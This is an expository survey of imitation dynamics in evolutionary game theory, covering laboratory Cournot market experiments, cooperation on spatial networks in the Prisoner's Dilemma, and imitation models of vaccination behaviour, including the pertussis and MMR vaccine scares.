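| Start | 40, 40, 40 | 0 |
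| X | 20, 40, 40 | 0 → 400 |
| Y | 20, 30, 40 | 800 → 900 |
| Z | 20, 30, 36 | 1,200 → 1,224 |
| X | 30, 30, 36 | 680 → 720 |
| Z | 30, 30, 30 | 864 → 900 |

Such a path exists from every starting point, because the market is a potential game and each of these steps raises the potential. At the end of the path, no firm can gain by changing alone, so if a single firm experiments, the others don't copy it. Only the Nash equilibrium is stochastically stable.

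Apesteguia and colleagues proved both results within a single model to explain why Vega Redondo and Schlag had reached opposite conclusions. They concluded that whom people copy matters more than how they copy. Both results hold for any rule under which people never switch to an output that did worse than their own and sometimes switch to the one that did best. Three direct competitors who copy in proportion to the payoff difference therefore also end up at a price of zero. If the rule allows people to copy lower earners, the prediction is much weaker, because any state in which everyone chooses the same output can then persist, whomever people watch.

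If firms see both their rivals and their counterparts, the result depends on how they judge an output that earned different amounts in different markets. Suppose everybody produces 40 and one firm moves to 30, where it earns 300. Each of its two rivals sees an output of 40 earn 400 twice in its own market and nothing twice in the other markets. The rivals switch to 30 if they judge 40 by its average of 200, but stay at 40 if they judge it by its best result of 400. In this game, firms that use averages can end up at 30 or 36 in the long run, and those that use the best result can end up at 30, 36 or 40.

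### Sixty periods in Bonn

To test these predictions, Apesteguia and colleagues had 162 people play the market game for 60 periods in a laboratory in Bonn in 2002. Each player belonged to a population of nine and kept one position, X, Y or Z, throughout, with three players in each position. Every period the computer sorted the nine into three new markets. Players chose one of five letters without knowing that these stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. They knew only that their payoff depended on their own letter and those of two others, and that this rule stayed the same throughout.

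The experiment had three versions with 54 players each. The versions differed only in what players saw after each period: the letters and payoffs of their two rivals, those of the two players in the same position in other groups, or both.

| What players saw | Theory predicts | Average output, all periods | Average output, last 30 | Average payoff, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their rivals | 40 | 32.96 | 33.57 | 635 |
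| Both | 30 to 40 | 31.71 | 32.31 | 731 |
| The same position elsewhere | 30 | 30.32 | 30.71 | 824 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, and the differences are statistically significant. The game and its payoffs were the same, but players changed their behaviour depending on what they learned about others. The effect is much smaller than pure copying would produce, however. In computer simulations where players copied the best 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random, average output was 37.7 for those who saw their rivals.

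The average of 30.32 is weaker evidence for the Nash equilibrium than it seems, because choosing among the five letters at random would give an average of 29.8. The typical player in this version also varied output between periods almost as much as random choice would, with a variance of 54 compared with 57. In the questionnaire afterwards, 17 of the 54 players described their choices as random. The difference between the versions is better supported.

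Copying explains only part of the players' individual choices. Among players who saw their rivals, 59% of decisions fitted "copy the best", counting decisions to keep the same letter. Simulated players who chose at random fitted it about 35% of the time. This comparison overstates the theory's success, because the simulated players drew a new letter every period while the real ones kept theirs about half the time. Figures in Apesteguia and colleagues' 2005 version of the study imply that only about 11% of these players' decisions were switches to the best-paid letter they had just seen. Three times as many were switches to a letter that nobody in their market had used. Players varied widely, and across the three versions about one in ten copied the best or kept their letter in more than 80% of decisions.

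The payoff difference had the strongest effect on players who saw only their rivals. For each additional 100 points between a player's own payoff and the best one in view, the chance of changing letters rose by 4.8 percentage points among these players, 2.1 among those who saw both their rivals and others in their own position, and 1.0 among those who saw only others in their own position. Among players who did change, the chance of picking the best-paid letter rose by 5.5, 1.6 and 2.5 points in the same three groups. In the market example, the firm at 40 earns 200 more than its rivals, which would add 11 points to the chance that a rival who sees this and changes letters picks the best-paid one.

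The second set of numbers may be partly automatic, because a player who already has the best letter faces a gap of zero and cannot switch to it, which makes switching to the best letter rarer at small gaps. The gap also explains at most 8% of the variation in whether individual switches went to the best letter. Which letter players switched to depended on the gap and hardly at all on their own payoff, as proportional copying implies, but whether they switched at all depended on both.

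Players copied their rivals more readily than people in their own position, and none of the theories explains why. Players did not know whether their rivals had the same payoff table, so copying someone in their own position was safer. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to copy those with whom they compete for the same resources. A few players worked out what was happening but could not stop it. One of them wrote, "I attempted to reach AAA but my co-players liked to play E."

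### A small difference in costs

Vega Redondo's proof requires all firms to have the same costs. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) shows that it fails if one firm has a fixed cost advantage, however small, provided that firms can adjust their output in small enough steps.

Suppose one of the three firms receives a bonus of 50 per period whatever it produces. All three produce 40 and earn nothing apart from the bonus. If the favoured firm cuts its output to 33, the price rises to 7, so it earns 33 × 7 + 50 = 281 while each rival earns 40 × 7 = 280. The rivals do not know about the bonus, so they conclude that 33 is the better output and copy it. A further cut to 31 works in the same way. When the favoured firm cuts its output by δ, it loses δ times the new price relative to its rivals, and it still earns the most as long as this loss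 is smaller than the bonus. With steps of half a unit, it can lead the market down to 21 per firm, close to the output of a cartel.

Any firm can lead output back up, since a firm that produces more than its rivals earns more than they do while the price is positive. A chain of single mistakes therefore connects all these uniform states, and each is stochastically stable, so the theory predicts only that the market will spend some of its time at each. In simulations with mistakes in 10% or 20% of decisions, a bonus of 50 for one firm raised profits by more than a third, not counting the bonus.

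To test this with people, the same four economists ran the market in London with 45 students in fixed groups of three, again for 60 periods and without telling them how payoffs arose. Seven groups had equal costs, and in the other eight, one player received the bonus. Average output was 34.1 with equal costs and 34.7 with the bonus. In both treatments, the most common choice was 40 and profits were about 40% below those of the Nash equilibrium.

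With only 15 groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it showed no sign of the large effect seen in the simulations, and output differed slightly in the opposite direction. One explanation is that the students were trying to beat their rivals as well as copy them. A fixed bonus changes who is ahead but not which output most increases one's lead, which is 40 whether costs are equal or unequal. If so, imitation would contribute less to the competitive outcome than the theory claims. The version that Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) published under the same title proposes a mixture of imitation and other kinds of learning, which fits the students' behaviour fairly well.

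### Memory, understanding and time

Vega Redondo's firms also remember only the last period. If they remember one period more, the rivals of a firm that moves from 30 to 40 see that 40 earned 800, but they also remember that 30 earned 900 the period before, so they stay at 30. A lone firm that cuts its output from 40 to 30 still earns less than its rivals, so 40 remains stable too. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, shows that with this longer memory every output from the Nash equilibrium to the competitive level can be a long-run outcome.

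People who know more about the market also seem less inclined to copy. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, put 108 students in Barcelona into markets of two or three firms for 22 periods. The competitive output was 30 per firm, and the Nash equilibrium was 20 with two firms and 22 with three. Some students had a convenient table of profits and unlimited time. Others had one minute per decision and scrambled or incomplete information about prices, but the screen marked the output that had earned the most in the previous period. If people copy when a decision is too hard for them to work out, the second group should have moved towards 30.

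Under the hardest conditions, output in the last two periods averaged 22.4 with two firms and 26.4 with three, compared with 18.2 and 23.7 under the easiest. Output was still well short of 30 and showed no upward trend. The main difference was that choices were more scattered. In the markets with two firms, "copy the best" predicted individual decisions less well under the hard conditions than under the easy one. Unlike the players in Bonn and London, these students knew they were running firms and knew their production costs, so they may have seen that matching the largest producer would ruin the price.

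Players who start out knowing nothing may reach the same insight with practice. In *From imitation to collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) had people play for 1,200 periods. The players did not know the payoff function but had full information about their rivals' outputs and payoffs. Within 50 periods the markets became highly competitive, much as in the shorter experiments. After about 100 periods output began to fall, and it ended far below the Nash equilibrium, at a level where all the firms earn more. Models that Friedman and colleagues fitted to the individual decisions in a 2013 version of the paper suggest that the players had stopped copying their most profitable rival.

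## Copying neighbours: theory and laboratory tests

The three firms in the last section all sold in the same market, but people in a larger population mostly deal with, and see the results of, a few neighbours, friends or colleagues. This matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma where, as shown earlier, copying eliminates cooperation if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people meet only their neighbours, cooperators who live side by side can earn more than the defectors around them, and copying might then preserve cooperation, depending on the copying rule.

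### Cooperators on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May made this idea famous in 1992. Nowak (2006) describes their model in *Spatial Games*. Each player occupies one square of a large board and either cooperates with all eight neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns 0. Two defectors earn almost nothing. After each round, all players update at once, each adopting the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

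A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears immediately, but a two-by-two block of cooperators can grow. Each of the four has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A defector at the side of the block touches two cooperators and earns 2b. If b is below 1.5, the defectors around the block copy the cooperators, who earn more, and the block grows to four by four.

For larger blocks, the shape of the border matters. Along a straight border, each defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b, while the cooperators opposite have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5. The cooperators therefore advance if b is below 5/3. At the corner of a block of defectors, the corner player touches five cooperators and earns 5b. If b is above 8/5, this is more than 8, the most a cooperator can earn, and the defectors advance from the corners. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, both sides gain ground. Clusters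 of cooperators form, collide and break up, and from most starting positions the share of cooperators stays near 30%. Cooperators usually hold the majority when b is below this range, and defectors when it is above.

In Nowak's model, players always copy the best earner. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) systematically compared spatial and well-mixed populations and found that space helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only in a "small but important" range of payoffs.

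Local copying can also change the outcome when payoffs depend on the whole population, as in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*. Suppose a fifth of a population lives in one community and plays Hawk, and the rest live in another and play Dove. Hawks earn more than Doves, but if the two communities have no contact, everybody sees only their own strategy and nobody switches. If people copy only higher earners, nobody switches when Hawks can observe Doves but Doves cannot observe Hawks, either. Contact in both directions is enough for people to start switching.

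### Whose earnings people compare

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) looked for a general condition that favours cooperation on networks where everybody has k neighbours (k is distinct from the selection intensity K). A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, who receives a benefit b. Payoffs affect copying only slightly, an assumption called weak selection. Cooperation is favoured if a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of N with probability above 1/N, the chance for a newcomer with no advantage.

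Their main rule has the biological name "death-birth", because one individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. For people, it means that someone drops their own strategy and adopts a neighbour's, with higher-earning neighbours slightly more likely to serve as the model. Cooperation is then favoured in a large population if

b/c > k

To see why, consider a person who is choosing a new strategy and has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour. Each has k - 1 other neighbours. Strategies spread locally, so cooperators tend to live near cooperators, and under weak selection the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those other neighbours than the defector has. The cooperator therefore gains an extra b but pays c for each of its k neighbours, so it earns more than the defector if b exceeds ck.

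The argument fails if a person compares themselves with a neighbour. Among its other neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive b equally often, and only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating, so the defector earns more however large b is. Ohtsuki and his co-authors made this point about "birth-death" updating, in which a successful individual's strategy replaces that of a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) showed in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that under this rule no starting arrangement of cooperators helps cooperation spread.

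The same is true of pairwise comparison, in which a person looks at one random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, derive this result and the others from a single formula with two adjustable quantities: how many neighbours a person observes, and how much weight they give to their own earnings. If they weight their own earnings like those of each neighbour they see, and see s of their k neighbours, the condition for a large population is

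b/c > (ks + k - 2)/(s - 1)

When they see all their neighbours (s = k), this simplifies to k + 2, which Ohtsuki and his co-authors had already found. When they see only one (s = 1), the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough.

| What a person compares | Condition | With four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more neighbours, leaving themselves out | b/c > k | 4 |
| Themselves and all their neighbours | b/c > k + 2 | 6 |
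| Themselves and three neighbours | as in the formula | 7 |
| Themselves and two neighbours | as in the formula | 10 |
| Themselves and one neighbour | never | never |

Comparing one's own earnings with a neighbour's is bad for cooperation because it makes adjacent people compete. If people instead compare two neighbours' earnings, the competition is between people two steps apart, and cooperators can win it.

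These conditions do not cover strong selection, such as Nowak's rule of always copying the best. A favoured strategy may have only a slightly better than 1/N chance of taking over, so it can still lose most of the time. Small populations also need a larger benefit. Under the death-birth rule, Wang and his co-authors give the exact threshold as k(N - 2)/(N - 2k), which for four neighbours is about 4.3 in a population of 100 but 7 in a population of 16.

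People have many acquaintances and few close contacts, so the number of neighbours that matters may be smaller than their total number of contacts. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, measure this with an "effective degree" for networks where contacts differ in strength but everyone has the same total amount of contact.

### Students on a grid

Three experiments had people play this game. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 biology students in Germany played in groups of 16. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), 169 engineering students near Madrid played on a single grid. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, played in groups of 16. The grids wrapped around at the edges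 so that nobody sat on a border, and each player made one choice per round that applied to all neighbours.

| | Germany | Madrid | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 × 4 | 13 × 13 | 4 × 4 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47, 60 and 58 | 50 |
| Each earns if both cooperate | €0.30 | €0.07 | €0.10 |
| Defector against a cooperator | €0.40 | €0.10 | €0.12 |
| Cooperator against a defector | €0 | €0 | €0 |
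| Each earns if both defect | €0.10 | €0 | €0.02 |
| Cooperation at the start | 70% | over 50% | 50% |
| Cooperation later | kept falling | about 20% | about 30% |

The Madrid experiment came closest to Nowak and May's model. Its payoffs correspond to a b of 10/7, or about 1.43, at which clusters of cooperators should be able to grow. When Grujić and her co-authors simulated the copy-the-best rule on a 13 × 13 grid with these payoffs, cooperation ended at either zero or nearly 100%, depending on the starting conditions. The students' cooperation ended between those two levels. In the 60 middle rounds, the computer moved everyone to a new place after each round, and the students cooperated about as much as they did late in the rounds with fixed neighbours.

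The German groups support the same conclusion, and the comparison is cleaner because different students played the two versions. Cooperation started at 70.0% in the fifteen groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the ten groups with new neighbours every round, then declined similarly in both, with no lasting difference. A cooperator gave up €0.10 to provide €0.30, a ratio of 3, which is too low to sustain cooperation even under the most favourable rule in the table above. A copying model could therefore explain why cooperation fell, but the students' behaviour did not look much like copying.

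A player whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as she had could not switch by copying them. Yet defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases), and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (45 cases). Traulsen and his co-authors treat this as random exploration and note that most models assume far less of it. Grujić and her co-authors think much of it is deliberate. A player surrounded by cooperators may defect to exploit them, and a player surrounded by defectors may cooperate in the hope of encouraging others to do the same, which many of the Madrid students said they had tried to do.

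Whatever the motive, such switches break up clusters. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the German data and fitted three rules to it: copying the best neighbour and the Fermi rule, each with some random choices, and a form of conditional cooperation. In simulations, none of the three produced more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with changing ones, even on much larger grids; only copying the best neighbour without random choices did.

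### Why defecting looks like copying the best

In laboratory experiments, people did what their most successful neighbour had just done over 70% of the time in Madrid and about 75% of the time in Germany, but these figures are misleading as evidence of imitation.

In the German experiment, a defector earned €0.40 plus €0.30 for each cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator earned only the €0.30 for each. A cooperator therefore needed at least two more cooperating neighbours than a defector to earn more, which rarely happened, so the best earner in a neighbourhood was nearly always a defector. People who defected for any reason therefore usually appeared to be copying the best earner. If the best earner is a defector in 95% of neighbourhoods, and people defect 70% of the time without looking at anyone, their choices will still match the best earner's 68% of the time. In the German data, the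 share of apparent imitation and the share of defection were almost identical in every round.

A fairer test keeps each player's sequence of choices but randomly reassigns their neighbours in the data, then counts the matches again. Any matches with these random neighbours are accidental. In Madrid, a thousand such reshufflings produced about as many matches as the real grid, and nobody claimed in the questionnaire to have copied the best neighbour. In Germany, the real number of matches was slightly higher than in 10,000 reshufflings, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that some students copied, but that most apparent copying was coincidence.

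The same caution applies to an earlier estimate by Traulsen and his co-authors. In the first round they analysed, 62% of choices matched "copy the best". Since a random choice between two options would match half the time, they inferred that 76% of choices were random and 24% were copies. In their model, the random share then fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 30% by the end. But defection became more common during the same rounds, which by itself makes choices look more like imitation.

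The size of the payoff difference is more informative than a count of matches. Traulsen and his co-authors compared each player with the most successful neighbour who had chosen differently. The larger that neighbour's lead, the more often the player switched. A Fermi rule with K = 1.2 per euro fits this pattern. Under this rule, a player switches about 65% of the time when the neighbour is €0.50 ahead and about 35% when the neighbour is €0.50 behind. At the same payoff difference, defectors switched less often than cooperators.

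Even this does not prove that people compare earnings. A cooperator with many defecting neighbours earns less than they do, but she may switch to defection because her own earnings were low or because she resents how they treated her. To separate these explanations, experimenters have to vary what people can see.

### Showing and hiding earnings

If people copy neighbours who earn more, hiding the earnings should change their behaviour. Grujić and Lenaerts tested this in Brussels. In five sessions, with 80 people, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings after every round. In the other four, with 64 people, they saw only the choices. The game and the screen were otherwise the same, and the choices appeared as two colours to avoid the word "defect".

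Overall cooperation was nearly the same in both versions, falling from 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds. The distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly either, though one regression found slightly less cooperation when earnings were visible.

The individual decisions did differ. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted an equation for the chance that a player changes their choice, based on how many points the neighbours were ahead (a point was worth €0.02). It implies the following probabilities:

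| Neighbours' earnings compared with the player's | Chance of changing, earnings hidden | Chance of changing, earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points higher | 35% | 44% |

Players who could see that they were behind switched strategies more often, and those who could see that they were ahead switched less often, as copying by payoff comparison predicts. This is the best evidence for such copying from any of these experiments. But switching also rose with the payoff difference when players could not see it, at about 40% of the rate when they could. In other experiments everybody saw all earnings, so this part of the switching would have been counted as imitation too.

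Grujić and Lenaerts treated each of the 7,200 decisions as a separate data point, but the decisions came from 144 people in nine groups who reacted to each other, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. Grujić and Lenaerts point out that seeing a neighbour's higher earnings may provoke a stronger emotional reaction without an intention to imitate success. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no sign of imitation, but they note that all its participants received exact or averaged information about payoffs.

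Grujić and Lenaerts had also chosen payoffs that should favour cooperation. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the other player 5, so b/c was 5, above the threshold of 4 set by each player's number of neighbours. Earlier work had led them to expect 45% to 60% cooperation, and they conclude that the condition may need revision. A simpler explanation is that the payoffs did not meet the exact condition, which for a group of 16 requires b/c to exceed 7 even under the death-birth rule. The condition also does not predict how many people cooperate after 50 rounds, since it concerns a lone cooperator's chance of eventually taking over. The behaviour they observed resembles pairwise comparison more than death-birth, and under pairwise comparison weak-selection theory predicts that the network does not help cooperation at any b/c.

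### Imitation or conditional cooperation

The main alternative to imitation is that people respond to what their neighbours did, not to what they earned. In an experiment in Madrid, Grujić and her co-authors found that players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, their chance of cooperating again was above 50% if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The researchers called this "moody conditional cooperation", because a player's reaction depends on their own previous choice.

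In the last part, 91 of the 169 students behaved this way, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. A simulation in which everybody followed the average moody rule got the level of cooperation about right but made earnings far too equal. A simulation with the observed mixture of types matched both.

Moody conditional cooperation is hard to distinguish from payoff-driven switching. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so both explanations predict that she will defect. A defector with many cooperating neighbours earns a lot, so someone who cares only about earnings would keep defecting, as the moody players did. Ordinary conditional cooperators, who return kindness, would have been more likely to cooperate in that position. Dissatisfaction with one's own payoff would therefore best explain the defectors' behaviour, which is what makes the pattern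 "moody".

Changing the neighbours every round should help test for reciprocity, since players have no reason to reward or punish people they will not meet again. When neighbours changed in the Madrid experiment, players who had cooperated reversed their behaviour and cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The experimenters took this as evidence of reciprocity. But the 2012 reanalysis of the German data found the same moody pattern with fixed and with changing neighbours. The Madrid students had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, which may have taught them to distinguish the two situations. Each German group played only one version.

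In Brussels, players showed the moody pattern whether or not they saw earnings, so it cannot depend on comparing earnings. But neighbours' choices had only a small effect: each additional cooperating neighbour raised a player's chance of cooperating by 2.7 percentage points, or 11 points for all four, while having cooperated in the previous round raised it by 35 points. Much of what people did in these games reflects habit or lasting differences between individuals, which neither theory explains.

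The experiments support a limited role for imitation. Visible earnings make people more likely to leave a losing strategy and keep a winning one, as in the market experiments, but people often try something that nobody near them is doing. The rules that let cooperators survive on a grid require much more consistent copying than people showed.

Learning from one's own results may explain more than copying neighbours does. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) models moody conditional cooperators who adjust how strongly they react. It compares ways of making that adjustment, and only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, reproduces all the experimental findings. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes further experiments that either vary what players can see, as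 in Brussels, or record what information they ask for.

Some newer studies have moved away from copying. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models people who play more than one game at a time and revise their strategies by introspection. They compare their current strategy with an alternative, without looking at other players. The paper argues that pairwise imitation is less plausible when people face different partners, because a strategy that works for one person may not work for another.

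Other studies still use the replicator equation, but to summarise behaviour. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 326 people play the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing sum. Players passed for longer when the last step led to an equal split than when it left both with nothing. A replicator model with five types of player fits the results if players give some weight to the other person's earnings, 0.4 times the weight they give their own in the equal-split version and 0.1 times in the other. But each participant played only twice, which leaves little time for strategies to spread by copying. The fit shows that the model's resting state resembles what people chose, and they could also have made those choices by thinking about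 fairness.

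## Vaccination against childhood diseases

Bauch and Earn's vaccine game gives the equilibrium vaccination coverage when parents know their child's lifetime chance of infection, but it doesn't explain how parents would reach that equilibrium. Real parents hear about an outbreak, talk to other parents and sometimes change their minds. In 2005 Bauch replaced the equilibrium calculation with a model in which parents copy one another, and most later work on imitation and vaccines builds on that model.

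### Parents who react to current cases

Let x be the share of parents who favour vaccinating. Parents of newborns act on their current opinion, so x is also the vaccine coverage among newborns. Parents can change their opinion in either direction, but a vaccinated child stays vaccinated.

Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, restate Bauch's payoffs. Vaccinating pays -r_v, where r_v is the perceived risk of harm from the vaccine. Refusing pays -r_i m I, where r_i is the perceived risk of harm if the child catches the disease, I is the prevalence, and m turns prevalence into a perceived chance of infection. This is a rule of thumb: when cases double, the infection seems twice as likely. Under pairwise proportional imitation, with s for the speed of meeting and copying,

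dx/dt = s x(1 - x)(r_i m I - r_v)

Taking r_v out of the bracket leaves two parameters:

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(-1 + ωI)

The imitation rate κ equals s r_v, and the responsiveness ω equals m r_i/r_v. The product ωI is the ratio of the perceived risk of staying unprotected to the perceived risk of the vaccine. Vaccination spreads when prevalence I is above 1/ω and declines when it is below.

Without any disease, the odds x/(1 - x) shrink at the imitation rate κ. If κ is 0.09 per year, coverage takes nine years to fall from 90% to 80%.

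Bauch joined this equation to the epidemic model with births from the first section, in which the susceptible share changes at the rate

dS/dt = μ(1 - x) - βSI - μS

Here μ is the birth and death rate, β is the transmission rate, and γ is the recovery rate. Coverage x, previously a fixed number, now changes with opinion.

### Why coverage stays below the herd immunity threshold

At a rest point where some parents vaccinate and others refuse, the bracket in the copying equation must be zero, so I = 1/ω. Constant prevalence requires S = 1/R0, as before. Setting dS/dt to zero then gives

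1 - x = (1/R0)(β/(μω) + 1)

and since β/R0 equals γ + μ,

x = 1 - 1/R0 - (γ + μ)/(μω)

The first two terms together equal the herd immunity threshold. The last term is positive for any finite responsiveness, so coverage at this equilibrium is always below the threshold.

For a disease with an R0 of 10 that lasts 22 days on average, in a population with μ = 0.02 per year, the herd immunity threshold is 90%. If ω = 3,000, coverage is 62%, and 33 people in 100,000 are infected at any time. The formula from the first section gives an unvaccinated child a 73% lifetime chance of infection. Fully informed parents would therefore choose the same coverage if they thought the vaccine was 73% as bad as the disease.

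Later models often replace the rule of thumb with a better estimate of infection risk. *Imitation dynamics in vaccination under partial and temporary immune protection* (Doutor, Castelhano and colleagues, 2026) uses the chance that a susceptible person catches the disease before dying of something else, if prevalence stays constant. When immunity is lifelong, this chance is βI/(βI + μ), and setting it equal to the relative cost r gives exactly Bauch and Earn's equilibrium.

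Before vaccination begins, prevalence in the example is μ(1 - 1/R0)/(γ + μ), or 108 in 100,000. If ω is below about 920, parents worry less about the disease than about the vaccine even at this prevalence, and vaccination never spreads. Full coverage is an unstable rest point, like a population of Doves. With no disease, refusing has a higher payoff, so if a few parents refused, others would soon imitate them.

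### Why coverage can rise and fall in cycles

Even when the partial equilibrium exists, the population may not settle there. To check, one follows a small disturbance, which grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where λ solves

λ³ + (β/ω + μ)λ² + (γ + μ)(β/ω)λ + (β/ω)μκω x(1 - x) = 0

Disturbances die out if the product of the second and third coefficients is larger than the last one. Dividing both by β/ω shows that cycles appear when

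κω x(1 - x) > (β/ω + μ)(γ + μ)/μ

In the example, the right side is 62.6 and ω x(1 - x) is about 704, so cycles start once κ exceeds 0.089 per year. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of responsiveness.

| Responsiveness ω | Infected per 100,000 at equilibrium | Coverage at equilibrium | κ above which cycles start (per year) | Length of a cycle at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
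| 1,000 | 100 | 7% | 2.4 | 3.8 years |
| 1,500 | 67 | 35% | 0.32 | 4.6 years |
| 3,000 | 33 | 62% | 0.089 | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 82% | 0.020 | 12.0 years |

More responsive parents reach higher coverage, but slower copying is then enough to set off cycles.

The cycles arise because opinion lags behind the disease. Coverage keeps rising as long as prevalence is above 1/ω, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after infections do, or 1.6 years in the example. When coverage peaks, infections are falling fastest and susceptible people are fewest, and high coverage then removes still more of them. A few years later, refusal peaks when susceptible children are already plentiful, which feeds the next outbreak. Without imitation, births and infections would slowly return the number of susceptible people to normal, but fast copying is too strong for this correction to work. According to Chang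 and colleagues, a higher κ or ω also makes the swings larger.

These cycles are a weak point of the model. Copying is quite slow at a κ of 0.09, so the equations predict cycles under many plausible conditions. But Oraby, Thampi and Bauch (2014), in *The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, describe oscillations in coverage as very rare in real data.

The prediction depends partly on how parents perceive the vaccine's risk. Bauch kept it constant. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) describes an alternative in which parents hear about the total number of reported side effects and forget to divide by the number of children vaccinated. The vaccine then seems riskier the more people use it, and the copying equation becomes

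dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(h(I) - x)

where h(I) rises with prevalence. A new vaccine always spreads at first under this equation, because few side effects have occurred. Elimination is possible, but only if parents fear the disease so much that h(0), their concern when there are no cases at all, is above the herd immunity threshold.

Cycles now occur only for a middle range of imitation rates, and only if h is steep enough. When copying is very fast, coverage follows h(I) almost without delay, removing the lag that drives the cycles. Fast copying does not have this effect in Bauch's version, where the best choice is all or nothing, so parents would rush to vaccinate as soon as prevalence passed 1/ω and stop as soon as it fell below. *A geometric analysis of the impact of large but finite switching rates* (2023) also finds two critical switching rates at which the stability of the equilibrium can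 change.

### Two vaccine scares in England and Wales

Vaccine scares test a model more strictly than periods of stable coverage, which almost any model can be made to fit. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) used two scares. The first began in 1974 with media reports about alleged dangers of the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine, and the second began in 1998 with reports linking the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Pertussis vaccine coverage fell from about 80% to about 30%, and large outbreaks followed. MMR coverage fell much less.

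In both scares the press coverage was intense from the start, but vaccine coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suspected that refusal had to spread from parent to parent. They defined κ and ω differently from the 2005 model. In the notation used here, their equation is

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(-c(t) + ωI)

where c(t) is the perceived vaccine risk relative to its level before the scare, so c starts at 1. The equilibrium prevalence is now c/ω. In the earlier example, vaccination would eventually disappear if c stayed above 3.25.

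Nobody had measured how perceived risk changed, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya tried five simple curves for c(t). The simplest has three parameters and jumps up at the start of the scare, then declines linearly. The most flexible, curve 5, has five parameters and rises linearly, stays level, then declines linearly. They combined each curve with four models, giving 20 candidates. The rival equations below follow *Statistical physics of vaccination*.

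| Model | How coverage behaves |
|---|---|
| Copying and reaction to cases | The equation above |
| Copying only | dx/dt = -κ x(1 - x) c(t) |
| Reaction to cases only | x is a multiple of current cases minus perceived risk |
| Neither | x is 1 minus perceived risk |

They scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. The penalty is severe when data are few: with 18 annual data points, going from five parameters to seven improves the score only if the squared error falls by more than 43%.

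The test used actual case notifications to drive parents' behaviour in one round and cases from the epidemic equations in another. The model with both copying and reaction to cases outperformed the two models that had only one of these, usually by a wide margin. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because coverage in the copying-only model can only fall, so that model could never match the recovery. In the model that reacts to cases without copying, coverage jumps with every small change in infections.

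In *Statistical challenges and opportunities in modelling coupled behaviour-disease dynamics of vaccine refusal*, Bauch says this last model represents *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. But a rational parent would consider the risk over a whole childhood and have little reason to react to each year's case count, so the test doesn't rule out forward-looking parents.

The comparison with the model that has neither mechanism, in which coverage mirrors perceived risk, is more informative. The imitation model scored better under curves 1 to 4 for both scares. Under curve 5, the simpler model scored better in three of the four comparisons. The exception was MMR with simulated cases, where the imitation model with the simplest curve had the best score of all 20 candidates.

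Bauch and Bhattacharyya argue that a curve with enough free parameters can fit anything, and that there may be no real theory of risk perception that produces curve 5. This is reasonable, but curve 5 simply rises, levels off and falls. A scare that slowly gathered strength and slowly faded would look much the same, even if parents did not copy one another. Separating the two explanations would take surveys of what parents believed at the time.

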